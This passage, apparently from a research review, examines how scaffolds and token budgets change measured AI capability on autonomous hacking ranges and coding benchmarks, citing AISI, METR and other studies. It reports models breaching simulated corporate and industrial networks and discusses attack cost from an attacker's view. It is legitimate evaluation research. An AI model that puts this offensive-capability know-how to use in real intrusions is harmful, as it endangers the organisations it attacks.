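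Another experiment replaced the five high-level actions with 19 smaller ones, including ready-made exploits. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Having exploits available was therefore not enough, and bundling small steps into dependable actions seems to have mattered more. But this was a harsh test, because it also stopped the models from writing their own commands. When models kept the high-level actions but lost access to the database and the routes, each succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

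Of the model's abilities, planning is the one Incalmo most plausibly elicits. Caldera, an automated attack system with no language model, did poorly in the same study and often attacked its own machine. With Incalmo, Haiku 3.5 spent an extra 35 minutes in one trial because it broke into all 15 web servers twice. The quality of the plan therefore affected the result, but it is uncertain how much planning was necessary. A natural control would be to run Incalmo with a simple script that follows the toolkit's suggested routes, but Singer and colleagues varied only the models and the toolkit's parts. If a script did as well as Sonnet 4, the high scores would be very weak evidence of the model's ability.

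Which score a tester should use depends on the threat. An attacker doesn't care whether the skill comes from the model or the toolkit, and Singer and colleagues promised to release Incalmo publicly. For an attack on known, unpatched flaws, the relevant score is therefore the one with the toolkit. The command-line score better reflects what someone without a toolkit could do, and how the model might cope with flaws that no toolkit covers. Anthropic argued in 2025 that specialised scaffolds were becoming less necessary. Attacks would then be faster to set up and more widely applicable, which can increase the danger even if the highest achievable score stays the same.

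Anthropic also read Sonnet 4.5's failure on five networks as evidence of a critical gap in its ability to run attacks mostly by itself, and said this gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. The failures show a gap in what the model could do with a command line, but they are weak evidence about the most it could do, because weaker models using an existing toolkit had probably gotten into at least four of those networks.

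## Larger token budgets under a fixed scaffold

An attacker who can't improve a scaffold can still give it a larger token budget. A small budget can make two scaffolds score the same, as can any other limitation they share. If a task needs at least 20 million tokens, a simple scaffold and an elaborate one will both fail it with a budget of 2.5 million, but either might succeed with 50 million.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, describes a score at one fixed level of spending as the usual way to report an evaluation. The alternative is a curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, define it run by run. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run *i* has used when it first reaches its final score *s*ᵢ, which on a hacking puzzle is 1 or 0. Over *N* runs, the score at budget *t* is

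*y*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · I(κᵢ ≤ *t*),

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For puzzles with a flag, this is the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens. The curve can't fall, because a success stays on the record. What matters is how steeply it rises, and whether it has flattened by the time the tester stops.

### How compaction makes long runs possible

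Token budgets allow less work than their size suggests, because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model on every turn and these budgets count input as well as output. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 50 turns use 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) ≈ 2.5 million tokens, although the final history is only 100,000 tokens long. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that on one software benchmark, 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, or 34 times as many.

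In the same example, 100 turns use about 10 million tokens. By then, the history fills a context window of 200,000 tokens and the run has to end, even if the tester has allowed 50 million. Compaction removes this limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold, the model writes a summary once the history passes 130,000 tokens, and the summary replaces the earlier turns. With summaries of 10,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens would allow roughly 700 turns.

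A large token budget helps little if the scaffold can't manage a long history. Wei and colleagues gave their agent more turns and found that the context window could become the limit. The fixed scaffold in AISI's studies is a ReAct loop with compaction, which is simple but better suited to long runs than many scaffolds in the older comparisons.

### Fifty million tokens and a thousand turns

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from some of their private hacking tasks, run with very large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, using models released through November 2025. Extra budget had rarely changed results for earlier models, which lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer models productively used budgets 10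 to 50 times larger than usual.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks, if the set was the same 71 tasks that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond every model tested.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

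Individual runs were still cheap. At AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. These sums would hardly deter a serious attacker. Testers pay more because they need many runs. Testing ten models with five attempts at each of 71 tasks takes 3,550 runs, or about $35,000 at $10 each.

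AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much of the effect comes from the model rather than the scaffold. All the models used the same type of scaffold, so the differences between them suggest that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. But a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. If a weak model writes its own summaries, poor summaries could hold it back as much as poor hacking skills. A tester could check this by giving an older model summaries written by a newer one.

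### Cost per success

Budgets have to stop somewhere, and Irregular proposed a measure to help choose where. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Take ten runs at one task, where six would succeed after 4, 7, 8, 9, 14 and 18 million tokens and the other four never would. The tester's cap determines how many of the successes appear and how much the failures cost:

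| Cap per run | Successes, of 10 | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 49 million | 49 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 88 million | 22 million |
| 20 million | 6 | 140 million | 23 million |
| 50 million | 6 | 260 million | 43 million |

With a low cap, ten runs produce almost no successes. With a very high cap, most of the tokens go to runs that went wrong early. The average number of tokens per success is lowest somewhere in between. Raising the cap lowers this average as long as each additional success takes fewer tokens than the average so far. Here, raising the cap from 10 to 20 million tokens yields two more successes and uses 52 million more tokens, or 26 million per added success, which is slightly more than the average of 22 million.

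On their harder challenges, AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success falls and then rises as the token cap increases. AISI suggests using the minimum to capture capability without overspending. The minimum is a sensible guide to whether an attack is economical, but the score there can be well below the ceiling. In the example, the cap with the lowest cost per success gives a score of 40%, and doubling that cap gives 60% at almost the same cost per success. An attacker who wants to get into one particular bank therefore has good reason to raise the cap past the minimum.

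### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A larger token budget should have a clearer effect on a long attack than on separate puzzles, which rarely need hundreds of turns. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two of AISI's cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that ends with the theft of data from an internal database. The other, Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

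Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the agent. The 59% must be a relative gain. At 10 million tokens, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps on the corporate network. A gain of 59 percentage points would have raised that to nearly 29 steps, but the best single run at any budget completed only 22.

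Newer models raised the scores more than extra tokens did. At 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate network rose in eighteen months from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The step count somewhat overstates the agents' progress, because the later steps take longer. The best run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for all of them. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

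Those results were soon out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the corporate attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, none of the models AISI tested could complete the corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a 10-million-token cap would have seen only failures.

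A large token budget did not keep every model from stalling. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happened because a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. A scaffold with better planning or memory might help a model that struggles to sustain a plan, but would probably do little for one that lacks the skill.

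In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested another open model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the corporate attack in 1 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. By then, four closed models had completed the attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

Using the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, while AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones takes a human roughly 20 hours. Professionals in the ARTEMIS study earned $2,000 for up to ten hours of work, and at that rate 20 hours would cost $4,000. An $85 run is cheap by comparison even if it fails, so cost gives attackers little reason to stop at the token budgets testers typically use.

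AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50, and mentions a set-up error that gave the model a head start. The quickest success cost less than a full run of Opus 4.6 on the easier range.

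Each range is a single network, so ten attempts show how reliably a model can beat that network but are much weaker evidence about others. The Last Ones also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, an agent that takes 700 turns has more chances to get caught than one that takes 50, so success could level off at a much smaller token budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

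AISI summarises its results on shorter hacking tasks as a time horizon. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, and says this understates what frontier models can do. With that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

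In mid-2026, AISI also published horizons at 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the frontier estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the larger budget also makes progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year.

The 14-hour estimate is shaky. In AISI's earlier account of these tasks, the longest took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so the estimate exceeds the longest task unless AISI has since added longer ones. AISI had also said that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The estimates for the 40-minute model are better evidence because both fall within the range of task lengths.

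A token cap limits long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The token count scaled as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is only a rough guide, since it implies that an hour-long task needs roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while even a power of 1 would imply 60 times as many.

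The same relationship suggests that token budgets aren't the only obstacle. If they were, twenty times as many tokens should let a model handle tasks at least twenty times as long, but the measured horizons grew six- or sevenfold. Models presumably also fail on long tasks because they make mistakes they can't recover from, though the test has so few long tasks that it's hard to be sure.

Longer tasks would use more tokens even if models had not become better at turning extra tokens into success on a given task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two reasons for rising token use. A model that uses 50 million tokens on a task that takes a person two days may be fairly efficient, but one that uses as many on a ten-minute task is making up for low ability by working longer. AISI's curves hold the tasks fixed, so they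 show how much extra tokens help, but total token use is a poor measure of efficiency unless we also know how long the tasks take people.

### Where more tokens help less

The paper by McFadyen and colleagues covers seven benchmarks. They ran six models on five of these in the same scaffold, and for the other two reused AISI's data from 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones. On the first five, the effect of going beyond the largest budget in common use varied widely (the last column is calculated here from their averages):

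| Benchmark | Budget raised from | Budget raised to | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
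| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench gained almost as much per doubling of the token budget as FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little left to gain beyond the usual budgets, but they extended its budget by only 37%. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench did gain little from larger budgets. AISI also cites work by METR suggesting that returns may run out on some software tasks.

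How failed runs end helps explain the difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the scaffold told the model whether each submission was right, 31% of runs ended because the model kept giving nearly the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs ran out of tokens. Extra tokens can help a model that is still trying new things, but they do much less for one that has settled on a wrong answer.

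The benefit of a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. Hacking usually allows this, because the agent can see whether it got into the machine, so we should expect small budgets to understate agents' hacking ability by a lot.

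The hacking puzzles fit that expectation, although the evidence for continued growth is weaker than it sounds. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, by a test that compares the score at the cap with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counts as still growing if *g* is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model has 355 runs, five at each of 71 tasks, and two late successes are enough to meet that threshold. The result shows that none of the curves had gone completely flat, but not that another 50 million tokens would add much.

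On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one. A score that stops rising with more tokens can therefore mean that a model is stuck near the beginning of a task or that it has little left to do.

On the hacking puzzles, newer models improved mainly by bringing more tasks within reach and solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solve it, which rules out a single lucky success. Newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved, so a better model can need a bigger budget for tasks that have just come within its reach and a smaller one for tasks it could already do.

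So whether small budgets understate newer models more than older ones depends on how hard the tasks are. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and needed a larger budget only for the sixth. Extra tokens add almost nothing on puzzles like these, just as a better scaffold can't raise a score that is already 100%.

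### Spending a small budget in different ways

A single long run is only one way to use extra compute. In low-cost experiments on InterCode-CTF, Wei and colleagues compared several ways, using a version of the NYU agent without its "give up" option.

The best method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, which took only one more model call per attempt than plain retries. Raising the limit on turns from 10 towards 30 also helped significantly, but the gains shrank as the limit rose, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. The comparison used 36 puzzles, each worth 2.8 percentage points, so a difference of one or two puzzles between methods would mean little.

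Workflow refinement changes the scaffold. Wei and colleagues had the same model propose new versions of the agent's workflow and scored each one on 54 separate practice puzzles. The search found better workflows than the original, but progress was erratic because it relied on a single noisy score. It also used compute before the agent had attacked anything, which made it a poor choice on a small budget. Training the model on its own successes had the same drawback, and it falls outside the scope here because it changes the model.

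Some targets rule out most retries and rewritten instructions. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call such environments stateful and measure success there by a single attempt, so the attacker can only prepare in advance or make that attempt longer.

As models have improved, longer attempts seem to have become more useful relative to retries. Wei and colleagues' model tended to go in circles when given more turns, while AISI's newer models kept finding solutions after tens of millions of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones under the same total budget. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, though none of these covered hacking. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models solved more with a single long run. Testers who raise k in pass@k but keep each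 attempt short may therefore miss more and more of what a model can do.

### Reading a score taken at a small budget

If a model's score is still rising when the tester stops adding tokens, the final score is a lower bound, and the slope gives some idea of how much higher it could go. For example, a model that scores 20% at 1.25 million tokens and 25% at 2.5 million would score about 47% at 50 million if it kept gaining 5 points per doubling. That exact number isn't reliable, since the gains have to slow before the score reaches 100% and may slow much sooner. But a report that gives only the 25% score omits that it was still rising.

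AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. A budget is informative if more compute would no longer help the model get further, so that a failure reflects the model's ability and not only the cap. Evaluators have to find this budget again for each new model and set of tasks. Ten million tokens might be ample for an old model on short puzzles, but it was too little for any model AISI tested to complete The Last Ones. Readers can't check whether many published results used an informative budget, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed give no token limit.

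It's also easy to declare a plateau too early. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr recalls expecting early models to level off on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Scores seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data they kept rising. A tester would need to raise the budget several times, with enough runs at each level to distinguish a plateau from a few unlucky attempts.

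Small token budgets are still useful for tracking which models are ahead. When AISI matched open models with the earlier closed models that performed most like them, the matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A small-budget test may therefore rank models correctly while understating what they can all do, so it can't show that a model is unable to carry out an attack.

Even a curve that has flattened shows only the limit of one model in one scaffold. If an agent stalls because its summaries leave out a password it found 300 turns earlier, more tokens won't help, but a better memory tool might. AISI's long runs all used simple scaffolds, so they don't show how much an elaborate one would add at 50 million tokens. Most comparisons in which plain agents matched elaborate ones used far smaller budgets, often 30 turns or fewer, so they would have missed any advantage that appears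 only later in a run.

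## Scaffold comparisons in software engineering and assistant tasks

To test whether scaffold gains shrink as models get stronger, researchers have to run weak and strong models in the same scaffolds, on enough tasks to tell a small gain from luck. The hacking studies mostly don't meet this standard. For example, Tang and colleagues found a wider spread between scaffolds for stronger models, but they tested only three models on 17 challenges. Most of the better-controlled comparisons come from software engineering, because it has benchmarks with hundreds of tasks and many competing scaffolds. One preregistered study also tests general assistants on research questions.

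### Shrinking gains on software repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the code, and hidden tests decide whether it fixed the fault. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, collected public leaderboard scores for models that had run both in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal command-line loop, and in something more elaborate. OpenHands, for instance, adds file editing, web browsing and a Python session. The last two columns are calculated here from the scores:

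| Elaborate scaffold | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.60 | 0.57 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.47 | 0.25 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.60 | 0.39 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.07 | 0.18 | 12% |
| SWE-agent with extra tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.40 | 0.43 | 22% |
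| SWE-agent with extra tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.47 | 0.35 | 21% |
| SWE-agent with extra tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.60 | 0.27 | 17% |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands raised the score from 52.8% to 66.4%, a log-odds gain of ln(66.4/33.6) − ln(52.8/47.2) ≈ 0.57. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it raised the score from 64.9% to 70.4%, a gain of ln(70.4/29.6) − ln(64.9/35.1) ≈ 0.25. The gain shrank on every scale in the table, so having less room to improve doesn't explain the drop.

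Luck probably doesn't explain all of it either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent on this benchmark had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. OpenHands' gain fell by 8.1 points. That fall is calculated from four scores, so rerun noise alone would give it a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √4 = 3 points. The other rows add less support than they seem to, because they use the same mini-SWE-agent scores. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an unlucky run in mini-SWE-agent, all three of its gains would look too big.

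The trend continues with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), lists it at 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a gain of only 0.8 points. The mini-SWE-agent run used extended reasoning. With medium reasoning it scored 74.4%, which would make the gain 3.2 points. But the best score with Anthropic's own scaffold was 80.9%. Settings may have differed, so the extra 3.3 points aren't a clean measurement of the scaffold's effect. Still, the score shows that the ceiling was higher than the roughly 77% reached with both public scaffolds.

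AISI also found that the gap between simple agents and the best outside scaffolds narrowed on SWE-bench. The gap peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding increased the average success rate by almost 40%. (AISI doesn't specify whether this means 40 percentage points or 40% more solved tasks.) Historically, new models in a simple agent didn't even match the best agent from the previous generation.

AISI can't tell whether the later convergence reflects a general decline in what scaffolds add or something else, such as saturation or a lag in scaffold development. Saturation is unlikely to explain the early part of the decline, because OpenHands' gain on the leaderboard had already halved in log-odds when scores were between 53% and 70%. A lag is harder to rule out. People score a new model in a simple agent within days but may need months to adapt an elaborate scaffold to it, so comparisons soon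 after release tend to understate the gain.

### Ten models in two scaffolds

Because leaderboard entries come from different teams with different settings, Hu and colleagues ran their own scaffold comparison with ten open-weight models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek. They ranked the models by an outside index of coding ability and ran each one in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full coding product.

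On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another repair benchmark, OpenCode's lead with the Qwen models narrowed from 6.00 points (18 tasks) for the weakest to 2.67 points (8 tasks) for the strongest, a change that could easily be noise. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex scaffold and a strong one often doesn't need it.

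The DeepSeek-V4-Pro tie is better evidence of absorbed skills than a tie at 95% would be, because two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved. The 250-step limit per task doesn't seem to have caused the tie, since the model averaged 62 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 32 in OpenCode. But Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes for the test, which could have held back both scaffolds.

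The pattern reversed on larger, more open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent can run a finished program but has to write its own version from scratch, often in tens of thousands of lines of code. On 70 of these tasks, only the newest model in each family consistently did better with OpenCode. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to work out how to use an existing code repository for a practical task. There, OpenCode started to help partway through each family, from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onwards.

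Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the shrinking gain on repair tasks. These tasks follow a fairly fixed routine and usually involve small changes to a few files, so a scaffold has less to organise. Developers may also have trained their models specifically on repair tasks, because the industry follows these benchmarks so closely. In that case, the shrinking gain would partly reflect that training, and we shouldn't expect the same decline on tasks that developers have trained for less.

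### Which parts still helped strong models

On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They used the strongest model from each family, which scored 42.88 (Qwen3.7-Max) and 45.14 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) without any additions:

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max, points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
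| Add helper agents for jobs specific to the benchmark | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Add every component | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Replace it with OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Replace it with Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Helper agents were effective only when their jobs suited the task, such as testing whether the new program behaved like the original. General-purpose helpers for design, coding and repair lowered scores. This fits the hacking results, where extra agents also helped little unless the scaffold gave them useful work.

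One difference between the scaffolds was how much the agents explored the original program. On a task to recreate the data-processing tool jq, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original three times before it started writing, and the fuller scaffold helped by making it explore more.

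The loss from context compression matters for long hacking runs, which depend on the same technique, called compaction there. Compression cut the text sent to the model by more than half, but the agents also stopped after fewer steps, 41% fewer with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think it discarded requirements and debugging details that the agents needed later. Other ways of managing context can improve results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis in which changing only how a scaffold managed its context raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, on 169 repair tasks with a tight context window.

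The three most elaborate scaffolds finished within about two points of each other with both models, a possible plateau near 52. All three had a limit of 300 steps, which Hu and colleagues had reduced from the benchmark's usual 1,000 to save money. They also observed that some minimal-agent runs used up their budget on exploration and rushed the rest of the work. Until somebody repeats the test with 1,000 steps, we can't tell whether the models or the step limit caused the plateau.

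Special file tools don't help every strong model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared such tools with a plain command line, using three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model. The tools clearly helped the smallest model. For the middle one, the gain shrank to 1.6% on SWE-bench and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The largest did better with only the command line, by 3.6% and 5.6%, at a much lower cost. We would expect this if stronger models learn to do what the tools did for weaker ones. But the same kind of tool still helped Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, so a model can stop needing a component on one task and still need it on another.

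### Scaffold swaps and plain reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified using three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. Rerunning an agent also changes which tasks it solves, so they repeated many of the runs unchanged and compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of rerunning. The agents had no web access, because in earlier runs DeepSeek and Qwen agents had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

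On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Liu and Han then checked whether any scaffold reliably won particular tasks. With two Qwen models, the same pair of scaffolds had different results on the same task in both runs in 12 cases. The same scaffold won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. This supports the suspicion that much of the benefit from pooling different scaffolds comes from having more attempts.

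On the other 447 tasks, Liu and Han could measure small differences in score. These are the results for Claude Code, an elaborate product, compared with the minimal scaffold:

| Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code's lead in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | −1.8 | −4.7 to 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | −1.4 | −3.7 to 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 1.6 | 0.0 to 3.2 |
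| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.9 |

The average lead was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The intervals rule out a large gap in either direction, so this is much better evidence of a tie than a small study that finds no significant difference. If anything, the elaborate scaffold did slightly better with the stronger models, though a test for differences among the four models fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

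Even so, the tie is weak evidence about the ceiling for the strongest model, because Claude Opus 5.5 had only seven points left to gain on these tasks. On the hardest 45, it solved between 36 and 38 in every scaffold. No model had solved eight of those 45 with any scaffold in the first round of runs, so some may be close to impossible, and Opus 5.5 may have had almost nothing left to gain there either.

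Liu and Han also found larger differences between scaffolds on the 447 tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in either of the other two. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response is cut off at the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase could be due to chance, but it suggests that the length limit accounted for part of the gap.

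With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the easier set, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart. This pattern is consistent with OpenCode providing a real benefit on hard tasks, but its lead there is the largest of 21 such comparisons, so luck has probably inflated it.

Other studies report much larger gaps. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six scaffolds on 100 repair tasks in which one small model's scores differed by up to 44 points. A gap that large can come from an incomplete connection between the scaffold and the benchmark, so it may be weak evidence about whether planners or extra agents help a model. Liu and Han cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

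Scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Liu and Han capped the number of steps, so using more tokens didn't end a run early. In a hacking test with a tight token budget, a scaffold that used more tokens would run out sooner and could score lower as a result.

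### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Most repair tasks are fairly short, and an elaborate scaffold might help only on longer ones. In February 2026, METR tested whether specialised coding products increase a model's time horizon. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe. It now ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

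Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly helped. METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means recalculating them on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Only the Opus comparison puts an elaborate product against a plain agent. In the GPT-5 comparison, Codex is closer to a simple loop, while Triframe is elaborate. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with the default that seemed to suit the model better.

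METR also checked whether a small token budget had hidden an advantage for Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run, and its results in Claude Code were still improving somewhat near that limit. When METR raised the budget to 32 million, the preliminary horizon barely changed, so it is unlikely that Claude Code was just running out of tokens. But METR raised the budget only for Claude Code, and the horizon could have stayed the same for other reasons, such as agents giving up early.

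The logs contain signs of that. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although no user was present, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks a prompt telling the agents not to give up could have helped moderately. A person normally checks in on these products, so they may do worse when left alone. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, though it thought it unlikely that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

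METR's result makes it less likely that switching to an off-the-shelf product would raise its published time horizons by much. METR didn't test a scaffold built to work for hours without supervision, which a serious attacker would want.

### The preregistered test on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* most directly tests the hypothesis that scaffold gains shrink as models get stronger, because its author recorded that prediction before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. The study covered 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each.

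Five models ran in three scaffolds. The first was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner wrote the steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater decided whether to continue. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then followed it. The frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were predicted to depend less on the scaffold than the mid-tier models.

The results did not support this. The table gives differences in percentage points, leaving out runs that a software defect had ended:

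| Model | Spread at Level 1 | Spread at Level 2 | Level 2 gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
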